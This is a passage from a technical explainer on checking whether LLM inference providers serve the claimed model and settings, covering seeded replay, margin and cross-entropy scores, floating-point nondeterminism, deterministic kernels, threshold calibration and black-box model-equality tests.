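| Token returned | Exact match | Margin score | Gaussian on the margin, σ = 0.1 | Error on every logit, σ = 0.1 | Inverse transform, σ = 0.05 |
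|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.15 | 0.067 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.986 |
| C | 0 | 0.85 | about 10⁻¹⁷ | below 10⁻⁹ | about 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

Both papers ran their experiments with Gumbel-max sampling, so they give no detection results for the inverse-transform score.

### Which wrong tokens look innocent

With Gumbel-max sampling, rounding errors can change the chosen token only when another token nearly ties with the winner. In the alarm clock analogy from the previous section, the waiting times are exponential and therefore memoryless, so when the first clock goes off, the remaining clocks behave as if they had just started. Each one's chance of going off next is again proportional to its rate. When B wins in the example, A comes second 82 per cent of the time and C 18 per cent. The runner-up is usually a token to which the model gave a high probability, so a mismatch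 caused by rounding will tend to look like a sensible choice of word.

With inverse transform sampling, the danger is at the boundaries between intervals. When B is the prescribed token, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere in B's interval. It is within 0.01 of A's interval 2.5 per cent of the time, and within 0.01 of C's interval just as often, although A is more than four times as probable as C. If $u$ were 0.89, just below the boundary with C, the formula would give C a likelihood of 48 per cent and A a likelihood of almost zero.

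In a real vocabulary, a token's neighbours are the tokens on either side of it in the list after filtering, and they may have nothing to do with the sentence. But a token's likelihood also depends on the width of its interval. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a neighbour with a probability of 0.0001 has a likelihood of at most 0.0008, even if $u$ is right beside it. A wrong token therefore looks innocent under this method only if it is both near $u$ and reasonably probable.

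A verifier who applied the wrong sampler's score would misjudge these cases. At $u = 0.89$, an honest provider using inverse transform sampling could easily return C. The Gumbel noise derived from the same seed does not affect that choice and could easily give C a large margin.

### Samplers without a formula

Karvonen and colleagues propose a Monte Carlo simulation for samplers that are too complicated for a formula. The verifier takes the logits from the replay, adds a small random error to each one, and runs the provider's sampling code with the shared seed. It repeats this with fresh errors, for example 1,000 times, and uses the share of trials that return the provider's token as that token's likelihood. The model runs only once, since the repetitions involve only the sampler. To save more time, Karvonen and colleagues perturb only the 100 largest logits and exclude all other tokens.

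In the example, with errors of standard deviation 0.1, A would come up in about 144 of 1,000 trials and C in none. The main weakness of this approach is that it can't tell very unlikely tokens apart. A token with a true likelihood of one in 10,000 would not appear in about nine out of ten simulations of 1,000 trials each, and would then get the same score as C. But Karvonen and colleagues found that the simulation often performed nearly as well as their likelihood formulas. It also lets a verifier support an unfamiliar sampler by copying its code, without working out any mathematics.

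### When a smaller model drafts the text

Speculative decoding is a likely use for such a simulation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model the customer asked for, called the target, computes its logits for all of them in a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues say this often makes generation two to three times faster, while Rinberg and colleagues give 1.5 to 2.5 times. In the standard version, the text still follows the target's distribution exactly.

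A token can enter the text in three ways. The first is acceptance of a proposal. As Zeng and Zanette (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think*, set out the rule, the program draws a uniform number $u$ and accepts a proposed token $x$ if

$$u\,q(x) \le p(x),$$

where $q$ is the draft model's probability and $p$ is the target's. If the program rejects a proposal, it discards the rest of the row and draws a correction token, with chances proportional to $p - q$ wherever that difference is positive. If it accepts the whole row, it draws a bonus token from the target's distribution, because the pass has already produced the necessary logits.

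Suppose the draft model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and proposes A, which has a probability of 0.490 under the target model. The program accepts A if $u$ is below about 0.816. Otherwise it draws B with probability 0.92 or C with probability 0.08, since the draft model gave those two tokens lower probabilities than the target model did. A therefore comes up with probability 0.6 × 0.816, or 0.490, which matches its probability under the target model.

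An ordinary replay would misjudge this text because whether A appears depends on what the draft model proposed and on a separate random number for acceptance, so the largest sum of target logit and noise no longer determines the token. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider record whether each token was an accepted proposal, a correction or a bonus token. The verifier then runs each model once over the finished text and computes the likelihood of every token given its recorded origin and the seed, either with a formula or by simulation. To do this, the verifier must estimate the numerical noise for the draft model as well as the target. The extra computation is modest because draft models are typically small.

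However, a dishonest provider could use the record to cheat by labeling a token with whichever origin makes it look most plausible. The verifier would have to check the labels too, for instance by confirming that a bonus token always follows a fully accepted row.

Neither of the 2025 papers tested such a replay. Both explain that vLLM 0.10 didn't support speculative decoding and that each of the technique's many variants would need slightly different rules. Newer versions of vLLM do support it, and Zeng and Zanette ran it in both vLLM and SGLang. But there still appears to be no published test of a seeded replay on speculatively decoded text.

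How much a replay can establish depends on the variant of speculative decoding. Some programs accept a draft token if the target model gives it a high enough probability, even if the target would have sampled a different one. Rinberg and colleagues point out that this increases the number of tokens an honest provider could have returned, which leaves more room for hidden messages, though a verifier could reduce that room by replaying the draft model.

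Stricter variants could make verification easier. *ReAnchor* (2026) describes one in which the target draws its own token at every position, and the program accepts the draft only as long as its tokens match the target's. At the first difference, the program keeps the target's token and discards the rest of the draft, so every token in the finished text is one the target drew. If the program also ties each draw to the seed and the token's position, the verifier can apply the ordinary replay without the draft model or a record of each token's origin.

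Zeng and Zanette's method, called DICE, meets both conditions when it arranges the draft as a tree of possible continuations. It computes the Gumbel noise from the request's seed, the token's absolute position and its place in the vocabulary, and uses the noise to predict which tokens the target will choose. The output is identical to what the target would generate alone with the same random draws, although a replay on another machine would still be subject to the usual rounding errors. They developed the method to increase speed, with gains of up to 24.6 per cent over strong baselines, rather than to check providers. They also apply it to a second design, which prepares the next round of drafts while the target checks the current one. That design keeps the standard acceptance rule, so a verifier would still need to know how each token was produced.

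## Why honest replays disagree, and how much disagreement to allow

A verifier with the right model, settings and seed still gets logits slightly different from the provider's. Computers round the result of every addition, and the two machines rarely add the same numbers in the same order. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, so adding 4 twice changes nothing. If the machine adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Language models commonly store their numbers in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant decimal digits, although the sums often run at higher precision. Engineers at Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

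### From a rounding error to a different token

The order of the additions depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the graphics processor. To multiply two matrices, a kernel adds up thousands of products for every entry of the result. When the server processes many requests in one batch, each processor core can compute whole sums. With only a few requests, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and add their partial results at the end. The batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server, so the same request can get different logits at busy and quiet times.

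Honest replays can disagree because the result for one row of a matrix can depend on how many other rows are computed with it. When engineers at Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices repeatedly, they got identical bits every time, but the first row of the result changed when they computed it alone instead of together with 2,047 others. They found that a common explanation, the unpredictable order in which parallel cores finish their work, is wrong for language models.

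Replays also differ because step-by-step generation and prefill give the kernels matrices of different shapes, even on the same machine. Attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, is especially sensitive to this. When the provider generates the thousandth token, the results for the previous 999 are already in a cache, whereas in a prefill pass the cache may be empty. Some kernels add up cached and new tokens separately, so the two passes can group the same additions differently.

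Different GPU models and software versions also use different kernels. A large model may be spread over several GPUs, each of which computes part of every sum. The order in which these parts are added can change the result with four GPUs, but not with two, because a + b equals b + a even after rounding. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-42* that under one common way of combining the parts, the order depends on a token's place in the batch.

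Mixture-of-experts models may amplify these errors. In each layer, a router scores many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the router picks. The token then passes through different weights, and its logits can change by much more than the original error. Karvonen and colleagues point out that when experts have limited capacity, the choice can also depend on other customers' requests in the same batch.

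In the last step, the draw, a small rounding difference can change which token wins. In the running example, B's logit plus noise is 2.25. Suppose the seed had given A noise of 0.24, for a sum of 2.24. If rounding on the provider's machine raises A's logit from 2.00 to 2.02, A wins there with 2.26, while the verifier still prescribes B. The verifier then records a mismatch with a margin score of 0.01.

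The filters can turn an equally small error into a large margin. Suppose top-p is 0.891 and the seed gives C noise of 2.50, for a sum of 3.00. On the verifier's machine, A and B together cover 0.8907 of the probability, just under the limit, so C stays in and wins. If the provider's machine computes B's logit as 1.81, A and B cover 0.8912, top-p removes C, and the provider returns B. The margin is 0.75, although B's logit differed by only 0.01. The verifier's filters can also remove a token that the provider returned. This happened to about one in every 2,000 tokens in Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B.

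Rounding can change the text even without any random draw. Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 runs. Starting at the 103rd token, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

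### How often honest runs disagree

Karvonen and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 prompts with each of three models on several honest setups, then replayed them all with vLLM on a single Nvidia H200. For the two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, about 99 per cent of tokens matched on every setup, including an older GPU type (the A100), four GPUs together, and Hugging Face's library in place of vLLM. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, 97 per cent of tokens matched from a single A100 and 95 per cent from Hugging Face's library, both below the figure of more than 98 per cent that Karvonen and colleagues give for the method as a whole.

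Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured 250 honest responses from each of four models, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. They ran one request at a time, so changes in server load cannot explain these mismatches, and a busy server might produce more. The last column below is a calculation from their averages:

| Model | Type | Tokens that mismatch | Mismatches per response | Responses without a mismatch | Expected if mismatches were independent |
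|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | dense | 0.40% | 0.83 | 58.8% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | dense | 0.55% | 2.46 | 20.8% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | mixture of experts | 1.65% | 4.61 | 25.2% | 1% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | mixture of experts | 1.75% | 5.54 | 12.8% | 0.4% |

The two mixture-of-experts models had roughly three to four times the mismatch rates of the dense models, which send every token through all their weights. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think expert routing is a plausible reason, but they call this a hypothesis because the four models also differ in family and in the kernels that serve them. The earlier measurements support their caution. When provider and verifier both used a single H200 with vLLM, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B mismatched on only about 0.1 per cent of tokens, a lower rate than either dense model had in the same test. A model's mismatch rate can therefore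 differ greatly between setups, so a rate measured on one is a poor guide to the rate on another.

The mismatches were concentrated among near-ties, where rounding would be expected to cause them. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues sorted the tokens into seven groups by the gap between the two largest sums. In the group with the smallest gaps, below about 0.04, between 10 and 40 per cent of tokens mismatched, depending on the model. In the group with the largest gaps, above about 2.2, fewer than 0.1 per cent did. Within that group, the rate was higher for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones, so a wide-gap mismatch is weaker evidence against a provider that serves a mixture-of-experts model.

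### Some responses have far more mismatches than others

If mismatches fell on tokens independently and all responses were about equally long, the number of mismatches per response would follow a Poisson distribution. The share of responses with none would then be $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the average number per response. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 4.61, which predicts that about 1 per cent of responses would have no mismatches, but a quarter had none. The other responses averaged about 6.2 mismatches each.

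Differences in length explain part of this, since a short response has fewer tokens that could mismatch. Responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 279 tokens. If their lengths had been spread evenly between 0 and 512, about 12 per cent would have had no mismatch, less than half the observed share. Length explains even less for Qwen3-32B, whose responses averaged 447 tokens. Even if one in eight had been empty and the rest had run to the limit, the most extreme spread possible with that average, independent mismatches would have left 18 per cent of responses without one, compared with the 20.8 per cent observed.

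The type of text probably matters too. Gond and colleagues built a serving system that recomputes its own tokens and rolls back whenever the two versions disagree. It rolled back 3,351 times over 4,096 requests about scientific papers, but only 96 times over the same number of chatbot conversations, though the answers were about equally long (198 and 192 tokens on average). Prompt length could explain the difference, since the prompts averaged about 7,000 tokens for the papers and 300 for the conversations, but tests with artificial prompts showed no clear relation between length and rollbacks. One combination of prompt and answer lengths caused 1,536 rollbacks, while doubling the prompt length and keeping the answer length the same caused four.

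This unevenness affects how a verifier should estimate false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues tested their detectors on batches of tokens drawn at random from all of a setup's responses. This breaks up the clusters, so the average score varies less between batches than it would between real responses. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of random batches of 300 honest tokens would probably flag more than 1 per cent of honest 300-token responses. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each complete response as a single observation, which requires no assumption about the tokens within it.

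### Setting the tolerance

A verifier has to measure how much disagreement to accept, because no formula gives the amount in advance. In both studies, the verifier generates text on machines it trusts, replays it, and uses the resulting scores to set a threshold that honest text rarely exceeds.

Small calibration samples require some generosity. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues define seven events, such as a response containing at least one mismatch where the gap was above 2.2, and count how often each occurs in 125 honest responses. They don't use the observed rate directly, because it could be low by luck. They take the highest rate that would still have a small chance, $\eta$, of producing so few events. If an event never occurred in $n$ responses, this upper limit $q$ satisfies

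$$(1-q)^n = \eta.$$

They set $\eta$ to 0.005/7, which divides a total error of half a per cent among the seven events. If an event never occurs in 125 calibration responses, $q$ is 5.6 per cent, so the verifier still has to tolerate that event in one response out of 18. With 1,000 responses, the limit would fall to 0.7 per cent. More calibration data therefore makes the check stricter without raising the risk of false alarms.

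Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues require the mix of prompts, model, hardware and serving software to stay the same as during calibration, and they say a change in any of these may call for a new calibration. They also require the server to be known to be honest during calibration. If an intruder were already at work then, the verifier would count the intruder's mismatches as normal.

A verifier that checks several types of hardware can pool their scores and accept anything within the combined range. Karvonen and colleagues did this, and flagged only providers whose scores were worse than the pool's. Unusually good scores are not a reason to flag a provider, since one that uses the same hardware as the verifier will have them.

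Someone still has to decide which setups belong in the pool, and the measurements for Qwen3-30B-A3B show why this is difficult. The last two rows of the table are for setups with deliberate faults. One stores the cache of intermediate results in 8-bit numbers, and the other stores the model's weights in 4-bit numbers. The percentiles exclude tokens that the verifier's filters removed.

| How the provider ran the model | Tokens that match | 99th percentile of margin | 99.9th percentile of margin |
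|---|---|---|---|
| One H200, vLLM (same as the verifier) | nearly 100% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Four H200s, vLLM | 98% | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Four A100s, vLLM | 98% | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| One A100, vLLM | 97% | 0.61 | 4.02 |
| One H200, Hugging Face | 95% | 2.26 | 5.24 |
| One H200, vLLM, 8-bit cache | 96% | 0.52 | 1.80 |
| One H200, vLLM, 4-bit weights | 93% | 1.35 | 3.07 |

The Hugging Face run used the correct weights at full precision and a copy of vLLM's sampler. Yet its large margins were at least as bad as those of the compressed cache and, at these two percentiles, worse than those of the 4-bit model. Karvonen and colleagues judged these differences too large to count as noise and left the run out of their main honest pool. Hugging Face's library did not cause this problem with the two smaller models.

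Their decision to exclude this run is reasonable, because a pool that included it would have accepted providers with badly compressed models. But they applied the criterion inconsistently, keeping the single A100 in the pool even though its margins were also larger than the compressed cache's at both percentiles. Some cutoff is unavoidable, since a customer who wants to know only whether the provider used the right weights would accept the Hugging Face run, while one who wants the same behaviour as the reference installation would not. Karvonen and colleagues leave the choice to the user.

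They also propose a simpler procedure that doesn't require a collection of hardware. The verifier runs one reference setup, makes a small deliberate change to it, such as compressing the cache to 8 bits or raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, and accepts any provider that deviates from the reference no more than the altered setup does. The drawback is that a verifier who uses cache compression to set the limit can no longer object to a provider that compresses its cache in the same way.

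### Removing the noise

Engineers can also make the computation exactly repeatable, so that a verifier has no honest mismatches to tolerate. Thinking Machines did this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, they used one kernel configuration for all input shapes. For attention, they fixed the size of the pieces that the kernel splits a long text into. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250 because four cores are free, while the new kernel always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Fixing the size also keeps the order the same between step-by-step generation and prefill, as a replay requires.

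With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with Qwen3-8B, they took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 for ordinary vLLM. An earlier version had taken 55 seconds, and the engineers had done little to optimise the code.

SGLang's developers built a deterministic mode on this work. In tests of 50 trials each, reported in LMSYS's September 2025 announcement, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in each test. Deterministic runs took 34 per cent longer on average with the two faster attention libraries. At launch, the mode supported only dense models, with each model running on at most two GPUs. The developers recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and hoped to reduce the slowdown to below 20 per cent.

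Gond and colleagues later found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second, roughly in line with the developers' figure. The slowdown was greater when only some requests needed repeatable answers. A batch of eleven ordinary requests ran at 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

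Their own system, LLM-42, avoids most of this overhead with a method that resembles a replay check. It relies on most ordinary kernels adding in the same order whenever their inputs have the same shape. The server first generates tokens in the usual fast way, then recomputes them in fixed-size windows, typically of 32 to 64 tokens. It releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it keeps the recomputed token, discards the rest of the window and continues from there. It also replaces the cached intermediate results with the recomputed ones, so that small errors don't carry over into later tokens.

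In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. Even when every request required determinism, it was faster than SGLang's mode on all but one workload, where it was 6 per cent slower, and it recomputed at most 11 per cent of the tokens. These results come from one dense model, Llama 3.1 8B. A verifier with the same GPUs and software could in principle run the same windows and expect an exact match.

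By early 2026, according to Gond and colleagues, both vLLM and SGLang had adopted batch-invariant kernels, but deterministic inference was still largely confined to debugging and verification. Estimates of how much the kernels slow computation vary widely. Thinking Machines put the loss for matrix multiplication at about 20 per cent compared with Nvidia's standard library, while Gond and colleagues measured 63 per cent for the same lab's kernels on one of Llama's matrices. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2 to 5 per cent for its own kernels, but that figure covers the kernels alone and does not show how fast a busy server would run.

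EigenAI, a commercial platform, checks the companies that run its models by repeating their runs exactly. These companies deposit money, which they lose if a repeated run gives a different output. All parties must use the same GPU model, driver and software package. In the developers' own test, two machines with H100 GPUs processed a set of 1,000 prompts in 10,000 total runs, and the hash of the prompt, logits and tokens matched every time. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100.

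The hash changes if a single bit of any logit changes, and the logits of the two GPU types differed by only about one part in ten million. Differences that small would hardly ever change a token, so they matter little to a verifier who compares only tokens. But an exact comparison of hashes treats them as failures, so it is useless for checking a provider with a mixture of GPUs unless the verifier keeps a matching machine of each type. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary when providers use different hardware and software.

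Even on matching machines, a difference between runs doesn't prove dishonesty. Alves and colleagues found during testing that faulty memory had made some of theirs disagree, and they now require operators to turn on error-correcting memory.

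## Detecting a wrong model, a wrong setting or a faulty sampler

A threshold is useful only if faulty providers cross it and honest ones rarely do. To find out which faults a replay can expose, Karvonen and colleagues introduced faults into their runs of the three models whose honest mismatches they had measured (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B). They used 2,000 prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and limited each answer to 512 tokens. The reference configuration used 16-bit weights, a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95, a top-k of 50 and a fixed seed. Four other configurations were the honest variations in hardware and software described earlier, and another four each had one fault: an 8-bit cache, 4-bit weights, a temperature of 1.1 or the wrong seed. The paper reports about a million tokens of output for each of the nine configurations, although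 its tables of scores include only about 380,000 to 810,000.

The tables also cover a few extra faults, including 8-bit weights, a top-p of 0.85 and two versions of a simulated sampling bug. These are the figures for Llama 3.1 8B on a single H200, the same setup as the verifier's:

| Configuration | Tokens that match | Tokens outside the verifier's filters | 99th percentile of margin | 99.9th percentile of margin | Average cross-entropy |
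|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 99% | 0.04% | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 8-bit cache | 97% | 0.29% | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| 8-bit weights | 97% | 0.25% | 0.24 | 1.03 | 0.52 |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 0.92% | 1.04 | 2.69 | 0.56 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 0.85% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Top-p 0.85 | 97% | 0.00% | 1.12 | 3.48 | 0.37 |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 0.04% | 5.58 | 8.02 | 0.51 |
| Bug, top 2 tokens | 99% | 0.28% | 0.00 | 2.45 | 0.50 |
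| Bug, top 32 tokens | 98% | 0.91% | 0.00 | 1.39 | 0.51 |

Even with the wrong seed, 76 per cent of tokens match, because the model often gives one token such a high probability that no plausible noise could change the choice. Some of the other 24 per cent have very large margins. A response drawn with a different seed is still an ordinary sample from the model, so the average cross-entropy hardly changes, and a verifier who doesn't know the seed cannot detect the fault.

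If the provider uses a top-p of 0.85 and the verifier uses 0.95, the provider never returns a token outside the verifier's filters, because any token that survives 0.85 also survives 0.95. But the stricter filter sometimes removes the prescribed token, and the provider then returns another that may score much lower.

### How many tokens a verdict takes

For each fault, Karvonen and colleagues drew random batches of up to 10,000 tokens and averaged the capped margin scores in each batch. They fitted a simple classifier to these averages on half of the data and tested it on the other half.

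They report the results as an AUC. If one picks an honest batch and a faulty batch at random, the AUC is the probability that the faulty one has the more suspicious score. A detector can have a high AUC and still be impractical if it catches many faults only by also flagging many honest batches. The paper therefore gives a stricter figure as well, which counts only detections at thresholds that flag fewer than 1 per cent of honest batches. The table gives both for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, with the stricter figure in brackets:

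| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8708 (0.6737) | 0.7065 (0.5474) | 0.5930 (0.5105) | 0.5048 (0.5000) |
| 100 | 0.9999 (0.9976) | 0.9776 (0.7915) | 0.8317 (0.5372) | 0.5284 (0.4994) |
| 300 | 1.0000 (1.0000) | 0.9993 (0.9768) | 0.9218 (0.5866) | 0.5561 (0.4977) |
| 1,000 | 1.0000 (1.0000) | 1.0000 (1.0000) | 0.9786 (0.7177) | 0.6235 (0.4975) |
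| 3,000 | 1.0000 (1.0000) | 1.0000 (1.0000) | 0.9976 (0.9302) | 0.7016 (0.4975) |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 (1.0000) | 1.0000 (1.0000) | 1.0000 (1.0000) | 0.7688 (0.4975) |

The paper's best-known claim, an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, comes from this table, and the abstract of the 2026 conference version repeats it. By the stricter measure, the figure at 300 tokens is 0.977, and the detector needs about 1,000 tokens to separate the batches completely. The gap between the two measures is wider for the 8-bit cache, where the ordinary AUC at 1,000 tokens is 0.98 but the stricter figure is 0.72. A verifier that checks mostly honest providers should use the stricter figures, since otherwise most of its alarms could be false.

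The two smaller models gave similar results. Detecting 4-bit weights or a wrong seed took 100 to 500 tokens, while detecting the 8-bit cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000. Pooling several kinds of honest hardware made almost no difference for these models but a large difference for Qwen3-30B-A3B. With that model, when the verifier used exactly the provider's setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault, including the wrong temperature.

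The batches mix tokens from many responses, so these numbers show how much of a provider's traffic a verifier must check, not whether it can judge a single 300-token answer. Karvonen and colleagues say that batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens are enough for most purposes. At a few dollars per million tokens, a batch of that size would cost a few cents to generate.

### Why a small temperature error nearly disappears

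The wrong temperature is the only case in the table where detection fails. From 1,000 tokens on, its score on the stricter measure is 0.4975. The paper doesn't explain how it scales this measure, but the numbers fit a common convention in which guessing scores 0.5, perfect detection scores 1, and a detector that catches nothing below the 1 per cent limit scores 0.4975.

The reason lies in the margin score itself. Suppose both sides have the same logits $\ell$ and noise $g$, but the provider samples at 1.1 and the verifier replays at 1.0. The provider returns $t^*$ and the verifier prescribes $\hat t$. Since $t^*$ won on the provider's machine,

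$$\ell_{t^*} + 1.1\,g_{t^*} \;\ge\; \ell_{\hat t} + 1.1\,g_{\hat t},$$

so the prescribed token's lead in logits is at most

$$\ell_{\hat t} - \ell_{t^*} \;\le\; 1.1\,(g_{t^*} - g_{\hat t}).$$

The margin is this lead minus the noise difference $g_{t^*} - g_{\hat t}$. Subtracting it from both sides gives

$$\delta \;\le\; 0.1\,(g_{t^*} - g_{\hat t}).$$

The margin is therefore at most the temperature error times the difference between the two tokens' noise values. In the running example, suppose the seed gives A noise of 0.10 and B noise of 0.29, while C is far behind. A wins by 2.10 to 2.09 at temperature 1.0, but B wins by 2.119 to 2.110 at 1.1. The verifier records a mismatch with a margin of only 0.01, which looks like a rounding error.

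Nearly all Gumbel noise lies between −1.5 and 4, so two tokens' values rarely differ by more than 5.5 and the margin should rarely exceed 0.55. This agrees with the runs at temperature 1.1, where 99.99 per cent of the finite margins were below a limit of 0.43 to 0.51, depending on the model. Honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B on a single A100 had much larger margins, with one in a hundred above 0.61. These larger margins probably also explain the AUC of 0.77. If the faulty batches scored above the honest batches from three of the four setups in the pool but below those from the single A100, the AUC would be about 0.75, and a threshold high enough to avoid flagging the A100's honest batches would detect almost no faulty ones.

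The bound doesn't apply when the provider's and verifier's filters keep different tokens. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so more tokens pass the provider's top-p filter, and the provider sometimes returns one that the verifier's filters have removed. This happened to 0.85 per cent of Llama's tokens, about 20 times the honest rate, and to 0.40 per cent of Qwen3-30B-A3B's. The range in the honest pool was 0.01 to 0.12 per cent. Each of these tokens gets the capped score, so they can make a wrong temperature detectable even when the ordinary margins don't.

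Cross-entropy is better suited to this fault because it directly measures how improbable the text is. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average was 0.27 on every honest setup and 0.29 at the higher temperature, and a detector based on it succeeded where the margin score failed. But it needs a lot of text. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, a July 2026 study of audits that see only a service's answers, found that its test could not tell neighbouring temperatures apart with few queries. Among sampling settings, only a temperature of zero gave a strong signal.

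### A bug that affects one token in a hundred

To simulate a rare software bug, Karvonen and colleagues altered the sampler so that it chose 1 per cent of tokens uniformly at random from the top $k$. They tried $k = 2$ and $k = 32$. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin detected both versions with fairly small batches. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it did worse than cross-entropy when $k$ was 32 and failed completely when $k$ was 2.

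In a batch of 10,000 tokens, the $k = 2$ bug occurs about 100 times. In roughly half of those cases it picks the most probable token, which is usually the prescribed one, so only about 50 tokens are wrong. An honest provider with a single A100 has more than 200 mismatches in a batch of that size. Averaging adds all these margins together, and with a low cap, a nonsensical token adds no more to the total than a fairly large honest mismatch.

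But the wrong tokens are much more extreme than the honest ones. In the run with the $k = 2$ bug, the verifier's filters excluded about 31 of every 10,000 tokens, compared with 1 to 12 in the honest pool. With $k = 32$ the figure was 94, which means the sampler should have excluded nearly every token the bug affected.

Karvonen and colleagues recovered the signal by setting every score below the 99.99th percentile of honest margins to zero, capping the rest and then taking the average. This removes nearly all honest mismatches, while tokens outside the filters keep the maximum score. The detector then separated the $k = 2$ bug perfectly at 10,000 tokens, even by the stricter measure.

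A detector like this ignores the many small margins that reveal a compressed model, so it can't replace the ordinary average. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several detectors in parallel, which takes little extra compute because they all use the same logits. But each extra detector can add false alarms. A verifier who runs five detectors, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, could flag up to 5 per cent of honest batches and would need to tighten the individual thresholds to compensate.

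### Checks that need no shared seed

Many providers don't let customers set a seed, or don't say how they use it. Cross-entropy is the simplest alternative, since it needs the same single prefill pass as a replay and no cooperation from the provider. It can show that a text is about as probable as the model's own output should be. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that cross-entropy needs five to ten times as many tokens as the margin score to detect some faults, such as quantisation. This is because compressing the weights to 4 bits raises the average by only 0.06 in the Llama table, but individual tokens have a standard deviation of more than 0.9, so the average of 1,000 tokens is still uncertain by about 0.03. Cross-entropy also depends on the type of text. A list of consecutive numbers has a much lower cross-entropy than a list of random ones, even if the provider sampled both correctly.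 And a provider can tune a faulty configuration so that its average matches the reference.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole sets of answers instead. Their test collects several answers to each prompt from the service and from a reference copy, then counts how often two answers have the same token at the same position. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do, the two distributions probably differ. For one prompt, the distance that the test estimates works out as

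$$\sum_i \sum_v \bigl(P_i(v) - Q_i(v)\bigr)^2,$$

where $P_i(v)$ and $Q_i(v)$ are the probabilities that the reference and the service put token $v$ at position $i$.

The test needs only sample answers, not logits or weights. A customer can therefore use it to compare a closed model's current output with its output from a month earlier, which they can't do by replay. With 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer, it detected a typical alteration 77.4 per cent of the time, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. It almost always detected the replacement of one model with another, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four replacements.

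The distance compares each position separately, so it can miss a change in which words appear together. Suppose the reference answers "yes, safe" half the time and "no, dangerous" the other half. A faulty copy that answers "yes, dangerous" and "no, safe" equally often has a distance of zero. Real faults are unlikely to preserve the word frequencies at every position so exactly, and Gao and colleagues chose this measure because more complete ones need far more samples.

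*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on providers that recognise a test and answer it with the proper model. A provider could easily notice the same prompt sent many times, so the method sends each prompt once and uses ordinary user questions. The verifier generates many answers to the same prompt on its own copy of the model. It scores these and the service's answer by the average logarithm of their tokens' ranks, where the most probable token has rank 1. The result for each prompt is the fraction of the verifier's answers that score lower than the service's, so 62 out of 100 gives 0.62. Over many prompts, an honest service should produce results spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a standard statistical test checks for this.

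The verifier does most of the computation. By the earlier estimates of prefill speed, generating 100 reference answers takes as much compute as 300 to 1,000 replays of similar length. But the test did better than the one by Gao and colleagues when a provider sent only some requests to a compressed model. It checks only whether the ranks have the right distribution, and it could not reliably detect 8-bit compression.

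Quantisation seems much easier to detect from answers alone in some cases than in others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* found that detection depended on the model and the prompts. Suitable prompts did reveal a difference between 4-bit and 16-bit copies that did not appear between two honest runs.

Some services return the log-probabilities of their tokens, which allows a much cheaper check. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and averages the returned log-probabilities. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier audits. But the method shows only that something has changed since the last measurement, so it can't detect a compressed model that the provider has served from the start.

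### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

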